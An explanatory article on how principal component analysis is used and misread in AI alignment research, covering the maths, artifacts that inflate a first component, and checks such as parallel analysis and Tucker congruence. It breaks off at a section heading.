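# What the first principal component shows in alignment research

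## What does the first principal component compute?

Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces a large table of numbers to a few summary columns. It first finds the direction along which the rows differ most, called the first principal component, or PC1. It then finds the perpendicular direction along which they differ most, and so on until no variation remains. PCA is more than a century old, common across the sciences, and a standard tool in AI alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend.

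Alignment researchers tend to assemble a table, run PCA, and find that the first component (PC1) accounts for far more of the variation than the others. They then look at what lies at its two ends and name it "refusal", "general capability" or "alignment". For example, Ruan and colleagues took the scores of 77 language models on seven benchmarks (sets of test questions with known answers) and treated the leading components as capabilities. PC1 accounted for about 80% of the variation, according to Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Kearns suspects that PC1 mostly tracks model size, and the 80% figure is compatible with either interpretation.

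Three kinds of table are common in this research. In an activation table, each row is a piece of text given to a language model, and each column is one of the numbers the model computes internally while processing that text. In a score table, each row is a model and each column is a test. In a preference table, each row is a comparison in which someone chose the better of two answers, and each column is a measured difference between those answers.

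### From a table to a component

To find the first principal component of a table with n rows and p columns, the analyst first centres the table by subtracting each column's mean from its entries. The analyst may also standardise the columns, dividing each by its standard deviation so that it has a variance of 1. The next step is to compute the covariance matrix S, a p-by-p grid with the variance of each column on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of columns elsewhere. If the columns are standardised, S is the correlation matrix.

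Now give each column a weight, and give each row the weighted sum of its entries. If a is the list of weights, the variance of those sums across the rows is a′Sa, where the prime turns a column of numbers into a row. PC1 is the choice of a that makes this variance as large as possible. Doubling all the weights would always raise it, so the weights must also satisfy a′a = 1. The standard derivation, which Jolliffe, in *Principal Component Analysis*, sets out in full, maximises a′Sa − λ(a′a − 1). Setting the derivative to zero gives

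Sa = λa

An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue λ is the stretching factor. Multiplying both sides of Sa = λa by a′, for a unit-length a, shows that the variance a′Sa equals λ, so PC1 is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The later components are the remaining eigenvectors, in descending order of eigenvalue.

The entries of a are the loadings of the component, and the weighted sums are its scores, one for each row. The proportion of variance explained by PC1 is its eigenvalue λ divided by the sum of the column variances, which is also the sum of all p eigenvalues. Some software multiplies the loadings by the square root of λ. If the columns are standardised, each rescaled loading is the correlation between a column and the component. Because not all software rescales, loadings from two papers may not be directly comparable.

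Greenacre, Groenen and colleagues (2023), in *Principal component analysis*, apply PCA to five standardised indicators for 149 countries. The loadings on PC1 are 0.538 for social support, 0.563 for healthy life expectancy, 0.498 for freedom of choice, −0.004 for generosity and −0.381 for perceived corruption. PC1 explains 47.0% of the variance on average across the indicators. The share ranges from none of the variance in generosity to 74.4% of the variance in life expectancy. "National happiness" might seem a fair name for PC1, because it correlates at 0.850 with the countries' happiness scores, which were not used to calculate it. Someone who had looked at income first might have picked a different name, because national income per head, on a log scale, also runs close to the directions of life expectancy and social support.

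Suppose two standardised columns have correlation r. Their correlation matrix has 1 on the diagonal and r elsewhere. Multiplying it by the vector (1, 1) gives (1 + r, 1 + r), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1 − r, −(1 − r)). Both vectors are therefore eigenvectors, with eigenvalues 1 + r and 1 − r. If r is positive, PC1 is the sum of the two columns and explains (1 + r)/2 of the variance, which is 77.5% when r is 0.55.

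Two things about this small case carry over to large tables. The loadings are both 0.707 whether r is 0.05 or 0.95, so equal loadings are not evidence of a strong common element. And even at r = 0, each component explains half the variance because there are only two. The two eigenvalues are then equal, and any other pair of perpendicular directions would work equally well. For p columns that all correlate at r, with r positive, the first eigenvalue is 1 + (p − 1)r. Ten tests that correlate at 0.5 thus give a PC1 with 55% of the variance. In such a table, PC1's share of the variance depends only on the average correlation and the number of columns. To decide how many components to keep, analysts use rules such as parallel analysis, which compares the eigenvalues with those of random data.

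### What the analyst decides

The equation Sa = λa still holds if every loading changes sign, so the choice of which end of a component counts as "more" is arbitrary. Two programs can return components with opposite signs from the same table. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016) note in *Principal component analysis* that only the relative sizes of the loadings and the pattern of their signs are meaningful. Before reporting that a model scores high on an "honesty" component, a researcher has to use information from outside the PCA to decide which end represents honesty.

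Scaling matters much more. Jolliffe gives an artificial example with two variables, one a length and the other perhaps a weight. When the length is in centimetres, both variances are 80 and the covariance is 44. PC1 weights the two variables equally and explains 77.5% of the variance. When the length is in millimetres, its variance becomes 8,000 and the covariance becomes 440. PC1 then has loadings of 0.998 on the length and 0.055 on the other variable, and it explains 99.3% of the variance. The correlation is 0.55 in both versions, so the increase comes entirely from the change of units.

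Standardising the columns removes this dependence on units but introduces another assumption. As Greenacre and colleagues point out, it gives every variable the same share of the total variance, however much each one matters to the research question. In a score table, a test on which models barely differ then counts as much as a test that separates them widely. Activation columns already share a unit, which is a reasonable argument for leaving them unscaled, but PC1 will then give more weight to any column with an unusually large variance.

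Without centring, the calculation maximises the average squared distance from zero instead of the variance, and if the rows lie far from zero, the first direction tends to point at their mean. For a score table, centring is mostly a formality. But in some activation studies, each row is the difference between a model's activations on two contrasting texts. The column means are then the average difference in activations between the two sets of texts, and centring removes this difference even though it is often what the researcher wants to find.

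The components must also be at right angles to one another, even if the processes behind the data are not. Suppose two unrelated causes of equal strength push the rows of a table along directions 60 degrees apart. The algebra is the same as in the two-column case, with the cosine of the angle in place of r. PC1 runs midway between the two causes and explains 75% of the variance. PC2 runs along the difference between them and explains the other 25%. Neither component matches a single cause, so it would be wrong to name either one after a cause. Dyer and Kording (2023) argue in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* that principal components describe recordings of brain activity but may not line up with the factors that generated them, and that methods without the right-angle condition sometimes do better.

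The direction of greatest variance is not necessarily the one that matters. Jolliffe and Cadima analyse nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal. PC1 explains 78.8% of the variance, and all nine measurements load on it with the same sign, so "overall size" is a good name for it. But palaeontologists wanted to know whether the teeth came from more than one species, and the groups that suggest an answer separate along PC2, which contrasts length with the other dimensions and explains 16.7% of the variance. Jolliffe stresses that even the components with the least variance can be useful, because they expose outliers and combinations of columns that are nearly constant across rows. A behaviour that a language model shows rarely, or a safety property on which most models score alike, could easily lie in these low-variance components.

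### Factor analysis

Many papers use "component" and "factor" as synonyms, and some software offers PCA as an option within factor analysis. The two methods start from different equations. Let x be one centred row of the table, written as a column of p numbers. For PCA,

z = A′x and S = λ₁a₁a₁′ + λ₂a₂a₂′ + … + λₚaₚaₚ′

where the columns of A are the eigenvectors a₁ to aₚ and z holds the scores of that row. For factor analysis,

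x = Lf + e and S = LL′ + Ψ

where f is a short list of unobserved factors, L holds the loadings, and e holds a separate error term for each column. The factors here have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated with one another and with the errors. The errors are also uncorrelated among themselves, so Ψ has entries only on its diagonal.

PCA components are sums that can be computed exactly from the measurements. Factor analysis assumes that the factors produced the measurements, and an analyst can only estimate the factor scores. The model also splits each column's variance into a shared part and a unique part. The shared variance comes from Lf, and the column has it in common with others. The unique variance, in Ψ, belongs to that column alone and includes measurement error. In this model, all the covariance between columns comes from the factors.

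The two-column example shows how much this can matter. With r = 0.55 and one factor that loads equally on both columns, each loading must be the square root of 0.55, about 0.74, because the product of the two loadings has to equal the correlation. The factor then explains 55% of the variance, and the other 45% is unique to the individual columns. PC1 explained 77.5% of the variance in the same table. The extra 22.5 points are unique variance, which PCA doesn't separate from shared variance. The gap narrows as the number of columns grows. For ten tests that correlate at 0.5, PC1 explains 55% and the factor 50%, and for a hundred such tests, PC1 explains 50.5% and the factor still 50%. Score tables often have fewer than ten columns. Kearns makes the same criticism of PCA on benchmarks, where quirks of a single test, such as the phrasing of its prompts, are counted as part of the supposed capability.

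In factor analysis with two or more factors, infinitely many sets of loadings fit the data equally well. If L is the matrix of loadings and T is any rotation matrix, so that TT′ is the identity matrix, then replacing L with LT leaves the fit unchanged, because (LT)(LT)′ = LTT′L′ = LL′. Analysts choose among the sets by convention, usually with a rule that favours loadings close to zero or far from it, the most popular being varimax.

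Jolliffe shows the effect of rotation on the scores of 150 young children on ten subtests of an intelligence scale. All the correlations between subtests are positive. Before rotation, PC1 has loadings between 0.23 and 0.36 on every subtest and explains 47.7% of the variance, so it looks like a general factor. The next three components explain 11.3%, 9.6% and 7.1%. Varimax rotation, a technique from factor analysis, leaves the four components' combined share at about 76% but spreads it as 27.4%, 21.9%, 14.2% and 12.1%. The general factor disappears, and the first rotated factor has loadings of 0.26 to 0.49 on the five verbal subtests and 0.20 or less on the five performance subtests.

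Rotation does not by itself refute a general ability. When Jolliffe lets the rotated factors correlate, their correlations range from 0.11 to 0.42, so part of what the subtests have in common has moved from the loadings into the correlations between factors. The general factor and the group factors are two descriptions of the same four-dimensional summary, and choosing between them requires evidence from outside the table.

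### Summary and cause

This ambiguity is as old as the methods. Karl Pearson derived PCA in 1901 from a geometric problem, finding the lines and planes that lie closest to a cloud of points. Charles Spearman's *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904) proposed a single general factor to explain why different mental tests correlate positively. Harold Hotelling derived PCA again in 1933, in the algebraic form that textbooks still use. His aim was closer to Spearman's than to Pearson's. Jolliffe quotes him as seeking a "fundamental set of independent variables" that determine the measured ones. Critics soon objected that principal components were unsuited to that purpose. L. L. Thurstone's *The Vectors of Mind* (1935) extended Spearman's approach to several factors, and much of the book concerns how to rotate them.

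In Pearson's version, no other single direction reproduces the centred table with a smaller total squared error than the first component. This holds for every table, whatever process filled it in, which is why Jolliffe and Cadima can recommend PCA as a descriptive tool that needs no assumptions about how the data are distributed. Calling the component "refusal" or "ability" usually adds the claim that one property of the models produced the pattern. If a single cause accounts for everything the columns share, then the columns should be uncorrelated among rows where that cause has the same value. Changing the cause should also change the columns that depend on it. A large first eigenvalue implies neither. Dyer and Kording show that very different data can have identical principal components, using three scatterplots: a single oval cloud, several separate clouds, and the outline of a dinosaur.

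## What besides a single cause can produce a large first component?

If ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.5, PC1 explains 55% of the variance, whatever causes the correlations. The cause could be a single ability behind all ten tests. It could also be that the tests draw on overlapping subsets of hundreds of unrelated abilities, that models improved over time, that the sample mixes two kinds of model, or that a judge favors one style of answer. The correlation matrix is the same in each case, so PCA returns the same component.

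### Positive correlations are enough

If every pair of p tests has correlation r, the first eigenvalue is 1 + (p − 1)r. Real correlations vary from pair to pair, but the formula is still a useful guide because, with the mean correlation as r, it gives a lower bound on the first eigenvalue. That value is the variance of the equally weighted sum, and PC1 is the weighting with the largest variance.

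*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 12 benchmarks from a public leaderboard, with a mean correlation of 0.79. The formula gives a minimum first eigenvalue of 1 + 11 × 0.79 = 9.69. Zhu found 9.53, or 79.4% of the variance. This is slightly below the minimum because the 0.79 is a mean of rank correlations, while the PCA appears to use Pearson correlations. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) scored 24 models on 37 alignment behaviours, with a mean correlation of 0.54. The formula gives 20.4, and Petrova and Burden found 22.3. PC1 explains 60.2% of the variance in their table, and 55 of those 60 points follow from the average correlation and the number of behaviours.

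If all the correlations between tests are positive, every test must load on PC1 in the same direction, by the Perron–Frobenius theorem, though researchers sometimes present this as a further finding. The variance of a weighted sum is the total of aᵢaⱼrᵢⱼ over all pairs of tests, including each test with itself. If some weights were positive and others negative, dropping the minus signs would keep a′a at 1 and raise every term that paired a positive weight with a negative one, so the original weights could not have given the maximum variance. A weight of zero is also impossible, because that test's row of Sa = λa would equate a positive sum with zero.

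The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2007), in *g, a Statistical Myth*, showed that positive correlations alone can make a single factor explain much of the variance. He filled correlation matrices for five imaginary tests with random positive numbers and fitted one factor to each. Over a thousand matrices, the factor explained 47.1% of the variance on average, or 28.9% when the correlations were kept between 0 and 0.5. Shalizi puts the usual figure for real intelligence tests at between a quarter and two-thirds, often around a third.

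### Many causes that overlap

Real correlations need an explanation other than chance. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson offered one in the 1910s as an alternative to Spearman's general factor. In his model, each test draws on a large sample of small, independent abilities, and two tests correlate because their samples overlap. If there are 200 equally important abilities and each test adds up a random 100 of them, two tests will share about 50, which gives a correlation of 50/100, or 0.5. The PC1 of ten such tests accounts for about 55% of the variance, although on average fewer than one of the 200 abilities enters all ten tests.

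Shalizi simulated a messier version with 11 tests. Each test used between 1 and 500 abilities from a common pool of 500, plus up to 500 of its own, which made 2,766 independent abilities in all. He generated scores for 1,000 simulated people. One factor explained 47.8% of the variance, with loadings from 0.42 to 0.96, and the data passed a standard statistical test of whether a single factor was adequate (p = 0.709). The share of variance in this first run was high by chance, and the average over a thousand repetitions was 29.0%.

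In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another mechanism, mutualism, in which abilities start out unrelated but each one helps the others grow. In their model, an ability settles at its own limit plus a contribution from the level of every other ability. If two abilities have independent and equally variable limits, K₁ and K₂, and each adds 0.3 of its level to the other, their final levels are proportional to K₁ + 0.3K₂ and K₂ + 0.3K₁. These levels correlate at 0.6/1.09, or 0.55, so PC1 explains 77.5% of the variance in the pair.

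Defenders of g, a general factor in human intelligence, accept the algebra but think it misses most of the evidence. Shalizi had argued that intelligence tests correlate because their designers choose tests that do. In *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* (2013), the pseudonymous blogger Dalliard answers with test batteries whose designers saw no value in g, such as the 1989 Woodcock-Johnson, in which all 29 subtests still correlate positively. In a study of twins who took three batteries totaling 42 tests, all 861 correlations were positive, and the general factors from the three batteries were statistically indistinguishable.

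Dalliard counts that last result against Thomson's model, in which each battery should sample different abilities and so produce a different g. But the objection is strong only if the batteries draw on different pools of abilities. If each test in two ten-test batteries uses a random half of the same 200 abilities, the batteries' total scores correlate at about 0.91. Dalliard also quotes an objection from the psychologist Arthur Jensen that is harder to answer. Brain damage can destroy one ability and spare another, even when the two correlate highly in the population. If the correlation came from shared elements, damage to the first should also harm the second. Mutualism can explain such cases more easily, provided that abilities strengthen one another mainly while they develop.

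Dalliard argues that g would exist even if Thomson were right, just as people differ in height even though height is only a sum of bone lengths. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, eases this dispute by distinguishing psychometric g, the statistical regularity captured by the first component of a set of tests, from psychological g, a single capacity that causes the tests to correlate. Under Thomson's model and mutualism, psychometric g can exist but psychological g does not. Shalizi grants that IQ scores predict some things and that a single underlying variable may exist. He also concedes that his simulation produces too clean a factor, since real intelligence tests fail the one-factor test that his data passed.

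The mechanism matters to someone who wants to change a model's score, but not to someone who only wants to predict its score on one more test. Petrova and Burden suggest that if alignment behaviours cohere, training on one may carry over to others. Under mutualism, it should. With a single cause, it carries over only if the training changes that cause, not just the one behaviour. Under Thomson's model, the benefit reaches only behaviours that use the same small abilities. Petrova and Burden also acknowledge that the behaviours may cohere simply because developers apply similar training to many of them at once.

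### Trends and smooth drift

Progress over time can produce the same correlations as a shared ability. Suppose scores on ten tests all rise with release date, which accounts for half the variance in each test, and the rest of the variance is unrelated across tests. Every pair of tests then correlates at 0.5, and PC1 again explains 55% of the total variance. Krakauer warns of this in AI benchmarks, because developers build each model to improve on earlier ones. Early models do badly on every test and late models do well, which inflates the correlations when models from different periods are analyzed together.

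When the rows of a table are successive states of one system, even a trend is unnecessary. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied a point that takes a random step at each moment, in a space with far more dimensions than there are steps. No direction is favoured. Each position is the sum of all the steps so far, however, so neighbouring positions are close together and distant ones far apart. For a long walk, they derive the share of variance of the k-th component as

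6/(π²k²)

which is 61% for PC1 and 15% for PC2. The scores on the k-th component follow cos(πkt/n), where t is the step and n the number of steps. On PC1 the walk moves smoothly from one end to the other, as if it had a destination. On PC2 it goes out and comes back. If the steps do have a constant drift, PC1 picks out the direction of the drift. When Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein tracked the parameters of two image classifiers during training, the distribution of variance resembled that of a random walk with drift.

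Maxwell Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) describes a wider family of such effects. Data that vary smoothly over time or space, or that consist of the same brief signal at slightly different moments, produce wave-shaped components even if nothing in the data oscillates. In an example from the blogger Konstantin (2012), PCA on a thousand copies of one irregular signal, each shifted by a random amount, produces sine waves. This happens because the covariance between two points depends only on the distance between them, and any matrix with that pattern, wrapped around at the ends, has waves as its eigenvectors. Dyer and Kording's comment on Shinn's paper compares PCA on smooth signals to a filter that keeps low frequencies, which can make very different signals look alike.

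The same shapes turn up in work on the internals of language models. In a transformer, the standard design for these models, each layer adds its output to a running total, so the activations for one piece of text resemble a walk from the first layer to the last. *the purposeful drunkard*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes plots in which one component rose steadily with depth while another peaked in the middle layers and fell back. A random walk gives the same plot, though people had interpreted the two components as two behaviours of the network. However, a researcher notes in the comments that if a process does develop in stages, the turning points of such curves can line up with those stages.

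Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) considered this problem for their own results in *From Neurons to Neutrons*. They had trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei, and the networks' representations of proton and neutron numbers formed a spiral along the leading components. When they discarded all but a few components, the networks kept most of their accuracy. The representations also separated even numbers from odd ones, which is the more persuasive evidence against a phantom because smoothness alone would place neighbouring numbers next to each other.

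### Mixed groups and outlying dimensions

Combining two groups in one sample can produce a general factor that exists in neither group. Suppose ten tests are uncorrelated among small models and also among large ones, and each test has a variance of 1 within each group. Large models score two points higher on every test, and the sample has equal numbers of small and large models. The gap adds 1 to the variance of each test and 1 to the covariance of each pair, so all the correlations are 0.5 and PC1 explains 55% of the variance, compared with 10% within either group.

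More generally, if a fraction w of the rows belongs to one group, d is the difference between the group means, and W is the covariance within each group, then

S = W + w(1 − w)dd′

If data combine two groups with different averages, and the columns are unrelated within each group, the correlation matrix has the same form as in the one-factor model, S = LL′ + Ψ. The matrix alone therefore cannot show whether the correlations come from a continuous trait or from group membership. Dalliard mentions a likely human case, a study of 150 children that included an unusually large number with mild intellectual disabilities, which tends to inflate the correlations between tests. Petrova and Burden's 24 models may be divided in a similar way, since closed models average 4.05 out of 5 for alignment and open models average 3.41.

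Researchers who study activations often create the groups deliberately, for example by giving a model harmful and harmless requests. If the two sets differ enough in any respect, PC1 will almost certainly separate them. It could just as well reflect the requests' topic, wording or length as their harmfulness.

A few very large activation dimensions can also dominate PC1. Trained language models often have a handful of dimensions with values far larger than the rest, and the most extreme values tend to occur at particular places, such as the start of a text. Suppose a table has 4,096 uncorrelated activation columns. One column is 0 in 99% of rows and 1,000 in the rest, and each of the others has a variance of 1. The large column's variance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000², or 9,900, against 4,095 for all the others combined. PC1 is then that column, with 71% of the variance, and it separates 1% of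 the rows from the other 99%.

This is the same problem as Jolliffe's change from centimetres to millimetres, except that the scale comes from the network. Standardising the columns removes the problem, but leaving out the affected positions is often simpler. Either way, researchers should check the loadings before naming the component. If a single loading is close to 1 or −1, PC1 describes one dimension of the network, and a label such as "honesty" would need separate evidence.

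### One judge for every test

Shared-method variance is variation that scores have in common because of how they were measured. In research on language models, a likely source is using another model as the judge. Suppose 37 behaviours are unrelated, but one judge scores them all, and its bias toward certain models' general style accounts for 20% of the variance in each score. Every pair of scores then correlates at 0.2. The first eigenvalue is 1 + 36 × 0.2 = 8.2, and PC1 explains 22% of the variance. For a table of 24 models and 37 behaviours, Petrova and Burden calculate that the first eigenvalue of random data exceeds 5.34 only one time in twenty. A general factor due entirely to the judge's bias would therefore probably pass their parallel analysis.

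Petrova and Burden's own scores come from a single judge, Claude Opus 4.5. On 50 scenarios, its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of human raters, and they report negligible favouritism towards other Claude models. It is therefore unlikely that most of the differences in the scores are artefacts of the judge. The agreement with human raters is weaker evidence about the correlations between behaviours, because 20 of the 50 scenarios were clear passes or failures, which are easy to agree on, and people may share the judge's bias towards certain answers, such as longer ones. Petrova and Burden also warn that judge models may have blind spots in common.

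Psychologists have also used shared-method variance to explain away results they disliked. Robert Sternberg designed a test to measure analytic, creative and practical intelligence as largely separate abilities. The three correlated strongly, and according to Dalliard, Sternberg blamed the common method. But Nathan Brody reanalyzed the data and found that all three also correlated with Raven's, a separate intelligence test, and that the analytic score predicted practical outcomes better than the practical score did. If the correlations had come only from the format of Sternberg's test, they should have weakened with measures outside it.

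### The choice of rows and columns

An analyst can change PC1's share by choosing which tests to include. In Shalizi's first random matrix, the first factor explained 55.9% of the variance, and one test barely loaded on it. Without that test, the factor explained 67.9%. A researcher who drops tests because they "do not measure" the general factor will therefore increase the share of variance it explains.

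Adding similar tests has the same effect. Suppose three of six tests measure refusal and correlate with each other at 0.8, while the other three are uncorrelated with any other test. PC1 explains 2.6/6, or 43%, of the variance. Adding three more such refusal tests raises that to 5/9, or 56%, even though the models haven't changed. Published collections of alignment tests differ widely in how strongly their tests correlate. The average correlation in Petrova and Burden's is 0.54, while *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports 0.107 for another. With 37 tests, PC1 would have to explain at least 55% of the variance at the first average and at least 13% at the second. The models differed too, so the contrast isn't due to the tests alone.

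The choice of models can matter just as much. On the same four benchmarks, Krakauer finds that PC1 explains 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among those from September 2024 onwards. The earlier group has only eight models and the later one only four. Four centred rows yield at most three components, so PC1 would explain at least a third of the later group's variance whatever the scores. Zhu's leaderboard lists some models several times, under different reasoning settings. Keeping one row per model raises the first factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 90.2%.

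A narrow sample can also hide a factor. In 1964 the psychologist J. P. Guilford reported that up to a quarter of the correlations between diverse mental tests were indistinguishable from zero. His subjects were mostly university students, who differ less in ability than the general population. Dalliard cites a reanalysis that corrected for this, among other things, and found only positive correlations. A table that includes only the strongest models released around the same time might hide a factor in the same way.

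The type of correlation used can determine whether an analysis finds a factor. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for AI agents, PC1 explains 48.7% of the variance with Pearson correlations. With rank correlations, it explains 40.8%, and parallel analysis keeps no factors.

Finally, the analyst can swap the table's rows and columns, so that models are the columns and individual questions are the rows. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) uses this arrangement with 20 models and finds a dominant first factor on each of three datasets. A large first factor here means that the models tend to get the same questions right and wrong. Each question, rather than each model, gets a score on this factor, so "difficulty" would be a better name for it than "ability".

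## Which tests separate structure from artifact?

A correlation matrix alone can't show what produced it, so researchers compare the first component with random tables, a different sample of models, a measured confound, a second dataset, a test they left out, or a model's behaviour after they intervene on it. Each comparison can expose some artifacts but not others.

### More than noise

Kaiser's rule, from 1960, keeps every component of a correlation matrix whose eigenvalue is above 1. A standardised column has a variance of 1, so a component with a smaller eigenvalue accounts for less variance than a single column. But uncorrelated columns still correlate slightly by chance in a finite table, and PCA gathers these chance correlations into its leading components. *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention* notes that the rule regularly keeps too many factors for this reason. In a table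 like Petrova and Burden's, with 24 models and 37 behaviours, at most 23 eigenvalues are above zero, and they add up to 37. They average at least 1.6 whatever the scores are, so the rule would keep several components even if the scores were pure noise.

In the scree test, which Raymond Cattell proposed in 1966, the analyst plots the eigenvalues in descending order, finds by eye the "elbow" where a steep drop gives way to a gentle slope, and keeps the components before it. Many plots have no clear elbow, or have two. *On the Relevance of Assumptions Associated with Classical Factor Analytic Approaches* compares the rules on simulated data with four true factors and 200 rows. The scree test found four in most runs, but its estimates varied widely. With PCA, Kaiser's rule kept too many components, and parallel analysis did very well.

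John Horn introduced parallel analysis in 1965. The analyst generates many tables of independent random numbers with the same shape as the real one and computes their eigenvalues. If the largest real eigenvalue is above, say, the 95th percentile of the largest random ones, the analyst keeps the first component. The analyst then compares the second real eigenvalue with the second eigenvalues of the random tables, and so on until a component fails the test. In a popular variant, the analyst instead shuffles each column of the real table separately, which preserves the column's values, including any outliers, but removes the links between columns.

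For large tables there is a shortcut. Dobriban and Owen (2017), in *Deterministic parallel analysis*, replace the simulations with a result from random matrix theory. For n rows and p uncorrelated columns with a variance of 1, the largest eigenvalue is about

(1 + √(p/n))²

If the data are independent random noise, the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix should be about (1 + √(columns/rows))². With 24 rows and 37 columns this gives 5.0, close to the 95th percentile of 5.34 that Petrova and Burden calculated. With 50 rows and 10 columns it gives 2.1.

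A pass means that the columns are correlated by more than chance would explain, but not that they have one cause. Ten tests that correlate at 0.5 have a first eigenvalue of 5.5, far above 2.1, so they pass whatever produced the correlations. Smooth drift also passes, because shuffling the columns of a random walk destroys the order of its steps. The walk's first component, which explains 61% of the variance, then looks very large by comparison. Simulated random walks would be a fairer baseline for activations tracked from layer to layer.

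Shuffling does catch one artifact, a first component produced by a single high-variance column. If one of 4,096 unscaled activation columns has most of the variance, the shuffled tables contain the same column with the same variance. Their first eigenvalue is therefore about as large as the real one, and the component fails the test. Dobriban (2017), in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA*, proves that the method reliably finds large factors if the table has many columns and each factor loads on more than a few of them. With few columns, the test tends to be too strict because the shuffled columns keep the variance that the factors gave them, which inflates the noise estimate.

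For the same reason, a very large first factor can hide smaller ones, which Dobriban calls shadowing. In Zhu's table of 12 benchmarks, the first eigenvalue is 9.53, which leaves 2.47 for the other eleven. The second eigenvalue of random data is normally above 1, so a second component would need more than 40% of the remaining variance to pass parallel analysis. Keeping only one factor in a table like this is therefore weak evidence against a second. Dobriban and Owen suggest subtracting the first factor's estimated contribution and testing what is left, although this made the number of factors less stable in their simulations.

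### One strong component, two sets of conclusions

A component can easily pass a permutation test and still leave a study's conclusions open. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) investigated which concepts one language model can convey to another in words. In one part of the study, 14 open models labelled texts according to criteria such as "active voice" or "worldbuilding coherence". Each model's score on a criterion was its agreement with the consensus of the other models, corrected for unreliability. On the 950 criteria that all 14 models had scored, PC1 explained 80% of the variance, compared with 9% in permuted tables. The 9% is close to the minimum of 7.7%, which would result from an equal split among the 13 components that 14 centred rows can yield.

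The name "capability" also has some support here, because PC1 correlated at 0.95 with a capability index that the researchers had built from 240 simple judgements whose answers a program can check.

They then plotted the scores on each criterion against the capability index and sorted 1,270 criteria by the shape of the curve. Agreement was still rising among the strongest models on 884 criteria, levelled off at or above a reference level on 321, and levelled off below it on 65, which the researchers called "bounded". To check the index, they replaced it with the first principal component of five sub-scores from the same 240 judgements. The two versions rank the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.97, but 30% of the criteria changed category and only 12 were still bounded. The finding that bounded criteria tend to concern identity and social groups was no longer significant.

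The two axes space the models differently. The four strongest span 0.42 on the original index but 0.13 on the component, and whether a curve seems to level off depends on the spacing of its last few points. Parallel analysis can support the existence of a dominant dimension, but it doesn't test the spacing along it. Conclusions about thresholds, plateaus or rates of growth also need a reason to trust those distances.

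### Other rows, same component

The usual check on a component's stability is the bootstrap. The analyst draws rows at random with replacement until the new table is as long as the original, recomputes PC1, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. If two unusual models determine the component, its loadings will jump whenever a draw leaves them out. But the bootstrap only covers the variation it resamples. When Spangher and colleagues redrew the capability index from its measurement error, the most common verdict matched the original for 97% of criteria, but this did not show how much the choice of axis mattered.

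The bootstrap also treats the rows as independent, but models from one developer share training data and methods. It is therefore worth repeating the analysis without any of that developer's models. Neither check will reveal a bias that affects every row, such as a judge's tendency to score long answers higher.

To compare the loadings from two analyses, researchers often use Tucker's congruence coefficient. If xᵢ and yᵢ are the loadings of test i in the two analyses, it is

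φ = Σxᵢyᵢ / √(Σxᵢ² Σyᵢ²)

Tucker's congruence coefficient is the cosine of the angle between two factors' lists of loadings. It is calculated like a correlation, but without first subtracting the means. Proposed cut-offs for calling two factors equivalent range from 0.80 to 0.95.

Tucker's congruence coefficient doesn't subtract the mean from the loadings, so it can be high for general factors even when the pattern of loadings differs. Suppose four tests have loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 in one sample and 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in another. The order is reversed and the ordinary correlation between the lists is −1, but their congruence is 1.64/1.74, or 0.94. *A Modified Tucker's Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching* (Lovik, Nassiri and colleagues, 2020) discusses this weakness and cites a list of positive loadings for which no reordering brings the coefficient below 0.67. The paper's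 modified coefficient uses the absolute value of each product, which helps when signs flip between analyses but makes no difference when all the loadings are positive. For a general factor, high congruence therefore mostly confirms that the loadings are positive in both samples. A simple remedy is to shuffle one list many times and see how high the coefficient goes by chance.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) applies most of these checks to a set of factors. Contreras wrote 300 questionnaire items about the habits of language models, such as adding unrequested context or declining borderline requests, and gave each item 30 times to 25 models from 17 developers. The factor analysis used the 240 items that asked for a rating from 1 to 5. Parallel analysis suggested 19 factors, which Contreras attributes mainly to small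 effects of the method. He compared solutions with five to nine factors and kept five: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

The repeated runs may have contributed to the 19. Half of the runs gave 375 rows from only 25 models. By the formula above, the largest eigenvalue of 240 uncorrelated columns is about 3.2 with 375 independent rows and about 17 with 25. Counting repeated runs as independent rows therefore sets the threshold much too low.

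When Contreras compared the first 15 runs with the last 15, the congruence of the five factors was between 0.957 and 0.976. This shows that the models answer consistently, but both halves contain the same 25 models. Leaving out a developer's models was a harder test. At least 90% of the retained items stayed on their original factor each time, but congruence fell to 0.611 for verbosity without OpenAI's four models and to 0.806 for guardedness without Anthropic's three. Removing Kimi K2.5 alone lowered the congruence of boldness to 0.867. He also rotated each new solution towards the original before comparing them, which tends to raise these figures.

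Contreras then tested whether the factors predicted behaviour. The models answered 20 everyday prompts five times each, and 151 people rated a sample of the answers for the same five qualities. The average correlation between a model's questionnaire score and its human rating was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, though with 25 models its interval still included zero. The correlation for guardedness was −0.14, even though human ratings of guardedness agreed well with those of AI judges (0.63). For example, Llama 4 Maverick's questionnaire score for guardedness was slightly below average, but its human rating was almost two standard deviations above average.

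Unreliable ratings can't explain all of this, because Contreras estimates that correlations of 0.55 to 0.78 were still possible with them. The five factors are a fairly stable description of how these models fill in questionnaires, but "Guardedness" is a poor name for that factor if readers take it to mean that high scorers are more cautious in conversation.

### Holding a confound constant

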